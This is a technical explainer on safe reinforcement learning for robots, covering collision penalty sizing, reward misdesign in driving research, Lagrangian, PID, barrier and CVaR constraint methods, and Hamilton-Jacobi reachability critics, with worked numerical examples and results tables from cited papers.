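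Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reduced the problem to a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state in one step, and the other leads to the goal in two. Every step has a reward of −1, so the safe path has a return of −2. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the optimal policy goes there. The safe path is better only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

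They generalised this to the *Minmax penalty*. Writing R_min and R_max for the smallest and largest task rewards, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

min( R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/K ).

D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The larger the diameter, the more steps a robot could avoid by ending the episode early. K is the *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. K is 1 when actions have fully predictable results, and falls towards 0 as the results become more random.

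In the deterministic chain, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives −2. Suppose instead that each action at the start has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and the last step to the goal also fails a quarter of the time. The chance of ending safely is then 0.75 with one action and 0.25 with the other, so K is 0.5. D is still 2, so the formula gives −4. Comparing the two actions' expected returns directly shows that any reward below about −2.3 is enough. The formula is therefore stricter than necessary here, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as an exact threshold.

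Controllability matters because when a cautious action is only slightly safer than a reckless one, the penalty must be very large for that small difference in risk to outweigh a difference in task reward. Thomas and colleagues sketched an extension of their bound to random outcomes that has this problem, because it separates actions by whether their risk is above or below a fixed level, and two actions on opposite sides of that level can be almost equally dangerous. As written, the extension sets conditions that no penalty can satisfy all at once.

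A robot cannot easily measure D or K, so the practical version of the Minmax penalty assumes K is 1 and uses the gap between the lowest and highest returns the robot has learned to expect. This estimate of the penalty starts at zero and grows during training. In a grid world with lava, it grew more when the robot's moves were more random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues then tested the method on a Safety Gym task in which any collision ended the episode. It failed far less often than three standard algorithms, including two with an explicit cost limit of zero, but its returns were lower.

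The method covers only hazards that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase should count as less bad than hitting a baby.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the escape problem by limiting the step cost as well. Their tasks have no noise or discounting, and a violation ends the episode. If reaching the goal earns α, the violation penalty must be greater than α, and the step costs must total less than α on any path a rule-following policy takes. Finishing safely then always gives a positive return, and reaching the goal by breaking a rule gives a negative one. For the cup robot with its 120-step route, the step cost would have to be less than 1/120, or about 0.008.

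Their proof also holds only if the robot gets no extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, which makes learning difficult because the robot receives little feedback. Ni and colleagues therefore train on easier versions of the task first. They use the resulting policies to estimate the total step cost and to initialise training on the full task.

### Robots that learn to stand still

In theory, an enormous penalty would be enough, but the theorems describe the policy at the end of successful training, and a robot starts with a much worse one.

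Suppose early in training the cup robot breaks the plate in 30% of its attempts. Delivery earns 1, and a broken plate ends the episode with a penalty of 10. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, while standing still is worth 0. Trying is better than standing still only if the robot breaks the plate in fewer than one in 11 attempts, or one in 1,001 if the penalty is 1,000. An optimal policy never breaks the plate, so neither penalty affects it. But a robot that stops trying will not get the practice it needs to learn that policy.

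Large penalties are also hard for neural networks to learn from. If the penalty for breaking the plate is 15,000, the network that predicts returns must represent both that number and a difference of 0.07 between two routes. Massiani and colleagues warn that very high penalties may make this kind of training numerically unstable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training even in a small grid world without a neural network.

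A trained robot can end up standing still instead of doing its task if standing still earns reward. In the 2025 experiments by Massiani and colleagues, a simulated hopper received a penalty of 500 for falling and a regular reward for staying upright. It learned to hop forward when given a small bonus for randomness, but with a larger bonus, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Standing still was arguably the most robust behaviour, but it did not accomplish the task.

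Engineers usually respond by adding another term to the reward. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a legged robot trained to follow a commanded speed moved too cautiously to cross difficult terrain, so the researchers added a bonus for keeping its forward speed close to the command. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) also added a term, because its four-legged robot could otherwise stay in one place and collect rewards for smooth movement and steady feet.

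*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses penalties of 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash, and adds small rewards for moving and turning so that a simulated car does not freeze. However, a car driving in circles also collects those rewards. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) loses 10 points for running out of time, the same as for any other failure, so waiting is no better than crashing. The robot also receives a small penalty at each step, which makes crashing early slightly better than waiting if its other rewards are equal.

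### How many crashes a driving reward accepts

We can also reverse the cup robot calculation to find the crash rate below which a given reward function makes driving better than staying parked. If a successful trip earns 1, a crash earns −10 and staying parked earns 0, driving is better as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash. If trips are one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 10.5 km.

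In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this test to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten in detail, and could do the calculation for nine of those ten. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space.

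The other two ranked those outcomes correctly but still allowed frequent crashes. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the papers described its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. For the others, the human figures are rough, but the gap is so large that better estimates would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

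In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also encouraged habits that the designers associated with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. This can hide a mistake in the reward, because a policy may drive acceptably after a short training run but exploit the mistake with longer training.

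Designers might justify a small collision penalty by saying that a large one would teach the car not to move. Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting with a reasonably good driving policy, or with a small penalty that increases to its proper value as the car improves. Either approach would let the final reward reflect how bad a collision really is.

### Balancing several penalties

Most robots have more than one hazard to avoid, and each needs its own penalty weight. The weights determine how much each harm counts relative to the others. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) sets a penalty of 8 when the robot's body, head, hip or thigh hits something and 0.2 when its calf does, since light calf contact is acceptable. Forty calf contacts therefore carry the same penalty as one blow to the head. Whether that ratio is right depends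 on the robot and what it hits.

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable weights by hand. In their task, designed with video games in mind, a character had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the task reward, and trained a policy with every combination.

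| Requirements | Policies trained | Policies that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, so all seven weights met that requirement. The lava was in the way, and most combinations produced a policy that either entered it too often or did poorly at the task. The search with all three requirements used about a billion training steps without finding a good policy.

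Good weights may still exist. The search tried only seven values per requirement, and with one training run per combination, some failures may have been bad luck. A skilled engineer would also search more cleverly than a grid does. Still, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and changing the robot or the task may mean repeating the search.

Robotics researchers still set many weights by hand. The reward for walking in *Shape Your Body* (2026) contains more than a dozen penalties, with weights from 0.0001 for sudden accelerations to 40 for pushing a joint past its limit. Most of these penalties encourage a smooth, natural gait, so a wrong weight may only make the robot walk awkwardly, but a wrong weight on a penalty for hitting a person would be much more serious.

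Roy (2024) includes the arena study as a chapter of a thesis on choosing rewards, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and concludes that no single method suits every application. For tasks with several requirements, Roy and colleagues recommend that the designer state how often each behaviour may occur and let the algorithm adjust the weights during training.

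## Training under a limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a reinforcement-learning problem with a limit on expected cost. It asks for the policy that

maximises E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

while keeping E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over episodes, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. A robot that faces several hazards has a separate cost and limit for each.

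Discounting the cost can make the limit weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99, a plate that breaks at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total cost. A policy that broke the plate at that step in 70% of episodes would still meet a limit of 0.1. Some researchers therefore discount the reward but not the cost, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) do in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*.

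### Why a limit can be easier to choose than a weight

A limit has the same units as the cost, so an engineer can discuss it with a safety inspector. A penalty weight sets how much reward is deducted per unit of cost, and its effect is hard to predict before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside robotics in which at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. A systematic search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that worked with the limit directly could meet the requirement in one.

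Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable. Raising a limit from 0.1 to 0.2 collisions per episode openly relaxes it, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 12 to 11 looks like routine tuning, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. They still recommend penalties for mild preferences, which for a robot might include smooth movement. They warn that a policy can meet its limit in training but exceed it on new data.

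### Adjusting the weight during training

The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to train under a limit. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, but the algorithm adjusts the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the policy. With λ held fixed, train for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the cost. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs. Call the result J.
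3. Update the multiplier. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where η is a step size that the engineer chooses.

If the cost is above the limit, the multiplier λ rises, and the next policy is trained with a heavier penalty on cost. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

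The method needs a limit that some policy can meet. If even the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.05 and the limit is 0.02, λ will keep rising throughout training. The method also needs enough episodes in each batch to measure the cost. Suppose the limit is one collision per 10,000 episodes and the policy is exactly at that limit. About 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no collision, and λ will fall after each of them.

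Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor proved in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) that a version of this method converges to a policy that meets the limit if the multiplier λ changes much more slowly than the policy and any policy that breaks the limit can be made safer by some small change. Their method trains the policy on discounted costs but updates λ using the original constraint, which avoids the discounting problem above.

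They also tested whether one fixed weight could suit several robots. They limited average torque to 25% on six simulated robots to prolong motor life, and compared several fixed weights with the adaptive one.

| Simulated robot | Torque, fixed weight 0.1 | Return, fixed weight 0.1 | Torque, adaptive weight | Return, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
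| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

A weight of 0.1 left the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit, yet it already prevented the half-cheetah from earning any reward. A weight of 100 reduced the swimmer's torque to 2.4%, but the humanoid's was still 30.5%. With the adaptive weight, every robot met the limit or came within two percentage points of it.

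The adaptive method did badly on the walker. With no penalty, that robot used 24.6% torque and had a return of 3,364, so the adaptive method missed a much better policy that was within the limit.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot is limited to 0.1 expected collisions per episode. It can take a fast route with a return of 10 and 0.4 expected collisions, or a slow route with a return of 6 and 0.05 expected collisions.

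With a fixed penalty weight p, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.4p and the slow one 6 − 0.05p. These are equal when p is 4/0.35, or about 11.43. The robot always takes the fast route, which has four times the permitted collisions, if p is below this value, and always takes the slow route if p is above it.

The best policy within the limit mixes the two routes. If the robot takes the fast route with probability x, its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.35x, which reaches 0.1 when x is 1/7. The return is then 6 + 4/7, or about 6.57. A weight of exactly 11.43 does not single out this mix, because every mix scores the same at that weight. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple mathematical problem, in which every fixed weight leads either to breaking the limit or to staying needlessly far below it.

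Now the multiplier λ adapts, starting at 0 with a step size of 10. The robot takes the fast route, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.3, and λ rises by 3. After three more such rounds, λ is 12 and the slow route is better. Its cost is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 a round until it reaches 11. The fast route is then better again, and λ jumps to 14. It falls by 0.5 a round back to 11, and the cycle repeats.

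Each cycle has one round on the fast route and six on the slow one, so the average cost is (0.4 + 6 × 0.05)/7 = 0.1, exactly at the limit. But no single policy in the cycle has that cost. If the engineer stops training after the fast-route round, the finished robot will have 0.4 expected collisions per episode. If training stops after a slow-route round, the robot will be safer than required but earn 6 instead of 6.57.

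A smaller step size makes λ swing less but respond more slowly. With a step size of 1, the robot would spend its first 39 rounds on the fast route instead of its first four. Starting λ at a higher value would help, but the engineer would need to know roughly the right weight beforehand, which is what the method is meant to find.

Even without oscillation, the solution may not be what the designer wanted. The best policy takes the fast, dangerous route one time in seven, because the limit applies only to the average cost and reaching it earns the highest return. Relaxing the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would raise the return by about 0.114, which is 0.01 times the critical weight of 11.43. People who meet the robot on a fast trip face eight times the risk of those who meet it on a slow one, and the slow trips don't reduce that risk.

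### Checking the limit at every update

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), a method from 2017, does not build up a multiplier over many rounds. At each update, it looks for the new policy with the highest estimated return that stays close to the old policy and has an estimated cost within the limit. As Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write it in *CSPO*, the cost condition is

J(old policy) + E[A]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

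The *cost advantage* A of an action is how much more cost it leads to than the old policy's average choice in the same state. E[A] is the average of A over the new policy's actions.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route 10% of the time, and each update can change that figure by at most five percentage points. CPO would raise it to 14.3%, where the expected cost reaches the limit, and stop there. If the robot started at 40%, no single update could bring the cost within the limit. CPO would then lower the cost as quickly as it could, but the robot would exceed the limit until the sixth update.

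In practice, the estimates come from a limited number of episodes run with the old policy, and the method simplifies them further to make the problem solvable. It needs a lot of computation for large networks, and Belouadah and colleagues describe it as sensitive to approximation errors. In tests from *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, CPO and related methods kept rewards high but compromised safety on robots with many joints. Methods with a multiplier were generally the safest in those tests, although they struggled to learn the task on robot arms.

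### Making the multiplier respond sooner

In the two-route example, the policy switches all at once. A neural network policy usually changes gradually, but the oscillation remains. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest when the cost gets back down to the limit. The policy therefore keeps becoming more cautious, and the multiplier starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. When the multiplier has fallen far enough, the cost starts to rise again.

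Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a problem in control engineering. A PID controller, the kind that keeps an oven at a set temperature, combines three terms. For a penalty weight, they are

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest change in cost),

where the excess is J − d, and λ again cannot fall below zero. The ordinary multiplier has only the middle term. The first term responds at once to a violation and vanishes when the cost returns to the limit, which damps the swings. The third raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing, possibly before it reaches the limit.

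Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time, but the engineer now has three constants to tune. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but tests it only in simulation.

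An *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the multiplier and also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the excess:

λ(J − d) + (β/2) × max(0, J − d)².

The effective weight is then λ + β(J − d) whenever the cost is over the limit, so a large violation has an immediate effect. For the delivery robot with λ = 11 and β = 20, adding the squared term changes the best policy from always taking the fast route to taking it about 20% of the time, at a cost of 0.121. If each round of training finds the best mix, the costs in the next two rounds are 0.111 and 0.105, and the multiplier approaches 11.43 without cycling.

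*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined this squared penalty with a term that responds to the latest change in cost, like the derivative term of a PID controller. Its tests covered four simulated tasks and a physical gear-assembly task. In the hardest simulated task, a four-legged robot had to walk under three limits. Its joints could be more than 0.5 radians out of position in at most 1% of samples, move faster than 6 radians per second in at most 0.1%, and exceed 75 N·m of torque in at most 0.005%. The robot's physical limits were higher, at 0.6 radians, 8 radians per second and 80 N·m, so most violations would not have damaged it.

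Without constraints, the robot broke all three limits, with a position violation rate of 8.3%. With the new method, the three violation rates were 0.84%, 0.081% and 0.0036%, and the reward was 27.59. An ordinary multiplier also met all three limits, with a slightly lower reward of 27.07. The new method's advantage was larger on a simulated robot arm, where both methods met the limits but the reward was 33.7 with the new method and 18.7 with the multiplier.

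The squared penalty also needs tuning. Ding and colleagues normally set β equal to the multiplier's step size. The walking robot met its limits with β up to 20 times that value but broke some at higher values. Ding and colleagues suggest that a very large squared penalty dominates the training signal and amplifies noise. Without the term for changes in cost, several of five training runs also broke the torque limit.

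Belouadah and colleagues adjust the strength of the correction to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the network. Suppose the cost is 5 above the limit. If changing the network's parameters by one unit in the best direction lowers the cost by 10, the limit is about 0.5 units away. If the same change lowers it by only 2, the limit is 2.5 units away and the policy needs a stronger push. Their method, CSPO, therefore adds

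α × excess / (sensitivity)²

to the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit. In this example the addition is 0.05α in the sensitive case and 1.25α in the other.

They compared it with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The robots had to walk or swim without going too fast, or reach targets without entering unsafe areas. These are the results for four of the tasks, with the return first and the cost second.

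| Method | Ant | Hopper | CarGoal | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. PID control worked well for walking but had very low returns in navigation, and constrained policy optimisation often exceeded the limit. On the half-cheetah, however, PID control met the limit with a return of 2,798, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. CSPO depends on accurate estimates of how the cost changes, which are hard to get when violations are rare or sudden. It also adds a constant to choose, α, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for walking and swimming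 and 0.3 for navigation. They also proposed a rule that sets α from the size of the violation.

### Penalising before the limit

A multiplier that starts at zero gives the policy no reason to be careful until it has broken the limit. A *barrier* instead applies a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier. If the expected cost is s below the limit, it has the same effect as a penalty weight of

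1/(τs),

where τ is a constant. The weight would become infinite at the limit, so they cap it at τ.

With τ = 20, the delivery robot's effective penalty weight is only 1 when the cost is 0.05 below the limit, and it reaches the critical value of 11.43 when the cost is about 0.004 below. The best policy takes the fast route 13% of the time and has a return of 6.52, slightly less than the true optimum of 6.57. In exchange for this small loss, the barrier gives a single best mix of routes, so training need not cycle. If τ were 10, the weight could never exceed 10, and the robot would always take the fast route. The engineer therefore still needs some idea of the right penalty weight, although guessing too high does less harm than with a fixed penalty.

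The full method also adds a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost when the policy is near the limit. Yang and colleagues tested it on four simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, using six training runs each. It met the cost limit on all four and had the highest return of any method that did. On the half-cheetah, with a limit of 450, its average cost was 432, give or take 16. An ordinary multiplier averaged 515, give or take 294, so its results varied widely between training runs.

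Each limit is half the cost of an unconstrained policy. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it does not show that a robot within the limit is safe.

Barriers can also make a policy too cautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, but a robot with too much incentive to avoid risk may stay so far from the water that it never reaches the rock. The paper's method rewards the policy for keeping its cost below the limit, but the reward levels off, so the policy gains little by staying far below the limit. Above the limit, the reward turns smoothly into a penalty.

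### Limits on probabilities, worst cases and single steps

A designer can also limit something other than the average cost. Poupart (2025), in *Lecture 10*, sorts constraints by how strictly they must hold, much as Brunke and colleagues do, and also by whether they apply to each step or to the total over an episode.

Two cup robots each run for 100 episodes. One breaks a single plate in each of ten episodes, while the other breaks ten plates in one episode and none in the rest.

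| Measure | One plate in ten episodes | Ten plates in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average plates broken per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episodes with any breakage | 10% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 2 |

These robots have the same average cost, so a limit on the average cannot distinguish them. A limit on the probability of a violation, called a *chance constraint*, requires P(D > m) ≤ α, where D is the total cost of an episode, m is the highest acceptable cost and α is the permitted probability of exceeding it. If m is 0 and α is 5%, only the second robot passes, even though its one bad episode is much worse. A chance constraint suits harms that are about equally serious whenever they occur.

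*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. If that average may not exceed 1, only the first robot passes. Jiang and colleagues use a related limit on the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds m. With m = 1, the first robot never exceeds the threshold, and the second exceeds it by an average of 0.09 plates per episode. The strictest limit on totals requires D ≤ m in every episode, and both robots fail it when m = 0.

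Limits on individual episodes require the policy to keep track of the cost so far. A robot that may break one plate per episode can take a risk at the start that it should avoid once a plate is broken. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise the robot when the total passes m. They prove that a large enough penalty satisfies a chance constraint. It must be at least

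(best return without a limit − best return when every episode stays within m) / (αm).

If the two returns are 10 and 6 and m is 1, the penalty must be at least 80 for a 5% limit and 400 for a 1% limit. This guarantee holds for the optimal policy, which training may not find, as with the large fixed penalties discussed earlier.

*Saute RL* also adds information to the state, and is designed to keep every episode within the limit with probability 1. Its results on a simulated car show how much the cost of individual episodes can differ from the average. The costs below come from episodes during training. One episode in ten has a cost above the 90th percentile, and one in a hundred has a cost above the 99th.

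| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Saute RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

PID control had a lower mean cost than the ordinary multiplier, but its worst episodes had higher costs. With the CVaR limit, at least 90% of episodes had no cost, though a few still had high costs. Saute RL nearly eliminated the cost and lost only about 5% of the task score. Its mean cost was still above zero, so a few training episodes involved violations.

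A limit on cost at every step is even stricter, because a robot cannot make up for a dangerous moment by being careful for the rest of the episode. One approach gives each state its own multiplier, which could be high beside a stack of plates and zero in the middle of an empty room. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates these multipliers with a neural network. The network can wrongly assign high multipliers to safe states near a hazard, and its multipliers tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier does. The paper adds a squared penalty to reduce the oscillation. However, a high multiplier at the moment of harm may come too late to prevent it.

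## Training the robot to stay where harm can still be avoided

A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 8 m ahead and the car cannot steer around it. The car has broken no rule yet, but even if it brakes at once it will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A cost that counts collisions will stay at 0 until the impact 1.1 seconds later, even though the car can no longer avoid it.

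A training method can check whether the robot is still in the *safe set*, where it can avoid every future violation, instead of adding up costs. For this car, the set contains every combination of speed v and distance x where x is greater than v²/10. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop. The safe set also depends on the physics. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop on a dry road but 12.5 m on a wet road where it brakes at only 4 m/s². If it is 11 m from the obstacle at that speed, it is in the safe set only when the road is dry.

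### The worst moment still to come

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, gives every state a value based on the safety margin ℓ:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ],

where s₀ = s. For each possible way of continuing, we find the smallest margin that ever occurs. The value is the largest of these minimums. If it is positive, the robot can avoid every violation, and if it is negative, a violation is unavoidable.

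The car's margin is its distance from the obstacle. A negative margin is how far past the front of the obstacle the car would have travelled. The car does best by braking fully, and from 10 m/s it needs 10 m to stop, so the value is 2 when the obstacle is 12 m away and −2 when it is 8 m away.

Engineers traditionally calculate this value on a grid of states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that practical uses have had at most six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with each added dimension. With 100 grid points per dimension, six dimensions already require 10¹² points. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, counting the position and speed of each joint.

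Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn the value from experience instead. They checked the results against exact solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

### The safety Bellman update

The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin from the next state on. If s′ is the next state, then

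V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

This equation can have several solutions. For a parked robot that keeps a margin of 4 forever, it becomes V = min(4, V). The correct value of 4 satisfies this, but −10 does too, so training on the equation would never correct a critic that started at −10.

Fisac and colleagues solved this by adding a discount factor. For a state s and action a, the discounted safety Bellman update is

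Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

With γ = 0.9, the first update moves the parked robot's value from −10 to 0.4 − 9 = −8.6, and each later update removes another tenth of the remaining error. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also uses discounting to guarantee that learning converges to a single answer.

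The discount introduces error into the critic's values. Suppose a robot is on a path it cannot leave, with margins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The true value of every state on the path is −1. We can calculate the critic's values by working backwards from the violation.

| State | Margin | Calculation with γ = 0.9 | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | The violation itself | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) | −0.80 |
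| 3 | 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.80) | −0.52 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.52) | −0.17 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.17) | 0.25 |

The critic rates state 2, three steps before the violation, as unsafe even though the margin there is still 3. But it wrongly rates state 1 as safe, because each step back gives a tenth of the weight to the current margin, which weakens the effect of the coming violation. With γ = 0.99, the value of state 1 would be −0.86, correctly marking it as unsafe.

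The value assigned to the final state also matters. Tayal and Nambi's printed training target multiplies a final state's margin by 1 − γ, which here would turn −1 into −0.1 and raise the value of state 4 to 0.01. The critic would then give no warning before the violation. This is probably a misprint, since they describe final states as keeping their full margin, but anyone copying the formula should check it.

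### How far ahead the critic can see

Suppose the margin stays at m for n steps, then drops to −1 in an unavoidable violation. The critic's value at the start is m(1 − γⁿ) − γⁿ, which is negative only if γⁿ is greater than m/(m + 1). The table shows how many steps of warning this allows.

| Discount factor | Warning if the margin is 1 | Warning if the margin is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 2 steps |
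| 0.95 | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 22 steps |

The length of this warning in seconds depends on how often the robot acts. Tayal and Nambi used a discount factor of 0.95 for a wheeled robot with ten commands a second and 0.99 for an arm with fifty. With a margin of 1, both robots would get just under 1.4 seconds of warning. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more warning but makes each update correct less of the error, so some methods raise it gradually during training.

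Another form of discounting keeps the sign correct. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, derive it for robots that must reach a target and note that the same reasoning works for avoiding harm. For avoidance with one step per update, it becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ × max over actions of V(s′) }.

On the five-state path, this gives −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so all five states have the correct sign. But a state that is safe forever now has a value of 0, no matter how large its margin, because discounting shrinks distant margins towards 0. A state 44 steps from a violation of −1 has a value of about −0.01, which a neural network could easily confuse with 0.

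Learning one step at a time can also be slow, because each update carries information about a violation back only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a humanoid robot by training critics to predict whether a fixed walking policy would fall or be hit by a ball. On flat ground in simulation, the critic trained with the one-step discounted update gave only 22% of the longest possible warning before a fall, and it rated 49% of the states that led to a violation as safe.

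Their own method takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, up to 200, and sometimes also uses the critic's estimate for the state after them. It gave almost 100% of the possible warning and missed only 0.2% of the dangerous states. On the physical robot, with people throwing balls at it, the method gave 74% of the possible warning and rated 31% of dangerous states as safe, while the one-step critic gave 14% and rated 72% as safe. When people pushed the physical robot, a version that looked only about two steps ahead gave slightly more warning than the standard version, which looks further ahead, perhaps because noisy sensors made the distant future harder to predict.

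Random outcomes are also a problem because the update averages over possible next states. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a value of 3 or −1, the average is 1, so the critic can rate the action as safe even though it leads to harm half the time. Ganai and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces the margin with a yes/no flag for violations. The value is then the probability that a violation ever occurs, which is 0.5 in this example, and the designer has to decide what probability is acceptable.

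### Task reward where it is safe, recovery elsewhere

A safety critic needs a rule that connects it to the policy's training. Ganai and colleagues describe an autonomous racing system with two policies. When the critic rated the car's state as safe, the first policy drove and learned to earn reward. Otherwise, the second policy drove and learned to minimize the worst future violation.

ShieldVLA, the method of Tayal and Nambi, does this with a single policy. For each observation, the critic evaluates the policy's average action:

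- If Q is above a small threshold δ, the update uses only the task reward, exactly as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- If Q is at or below δ, the update ignores the task reward and changes the action in whatever direction raises Q.

The cup robot trains only on delivering the cup while it can still stop before touching the plate. Once its next command would make contact unavoidable, it trains only on moving away from danger. The critic learns alongside the policy, using margins that a vision-language model estimates from camera images. The finished policy runs without a runtime filter.

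The method still needs a cost budget. The weight on recovery updates adapts to this budget like a Lagrange multiplier, except that it has no effect where the critic predicts that a safe continuation exists.

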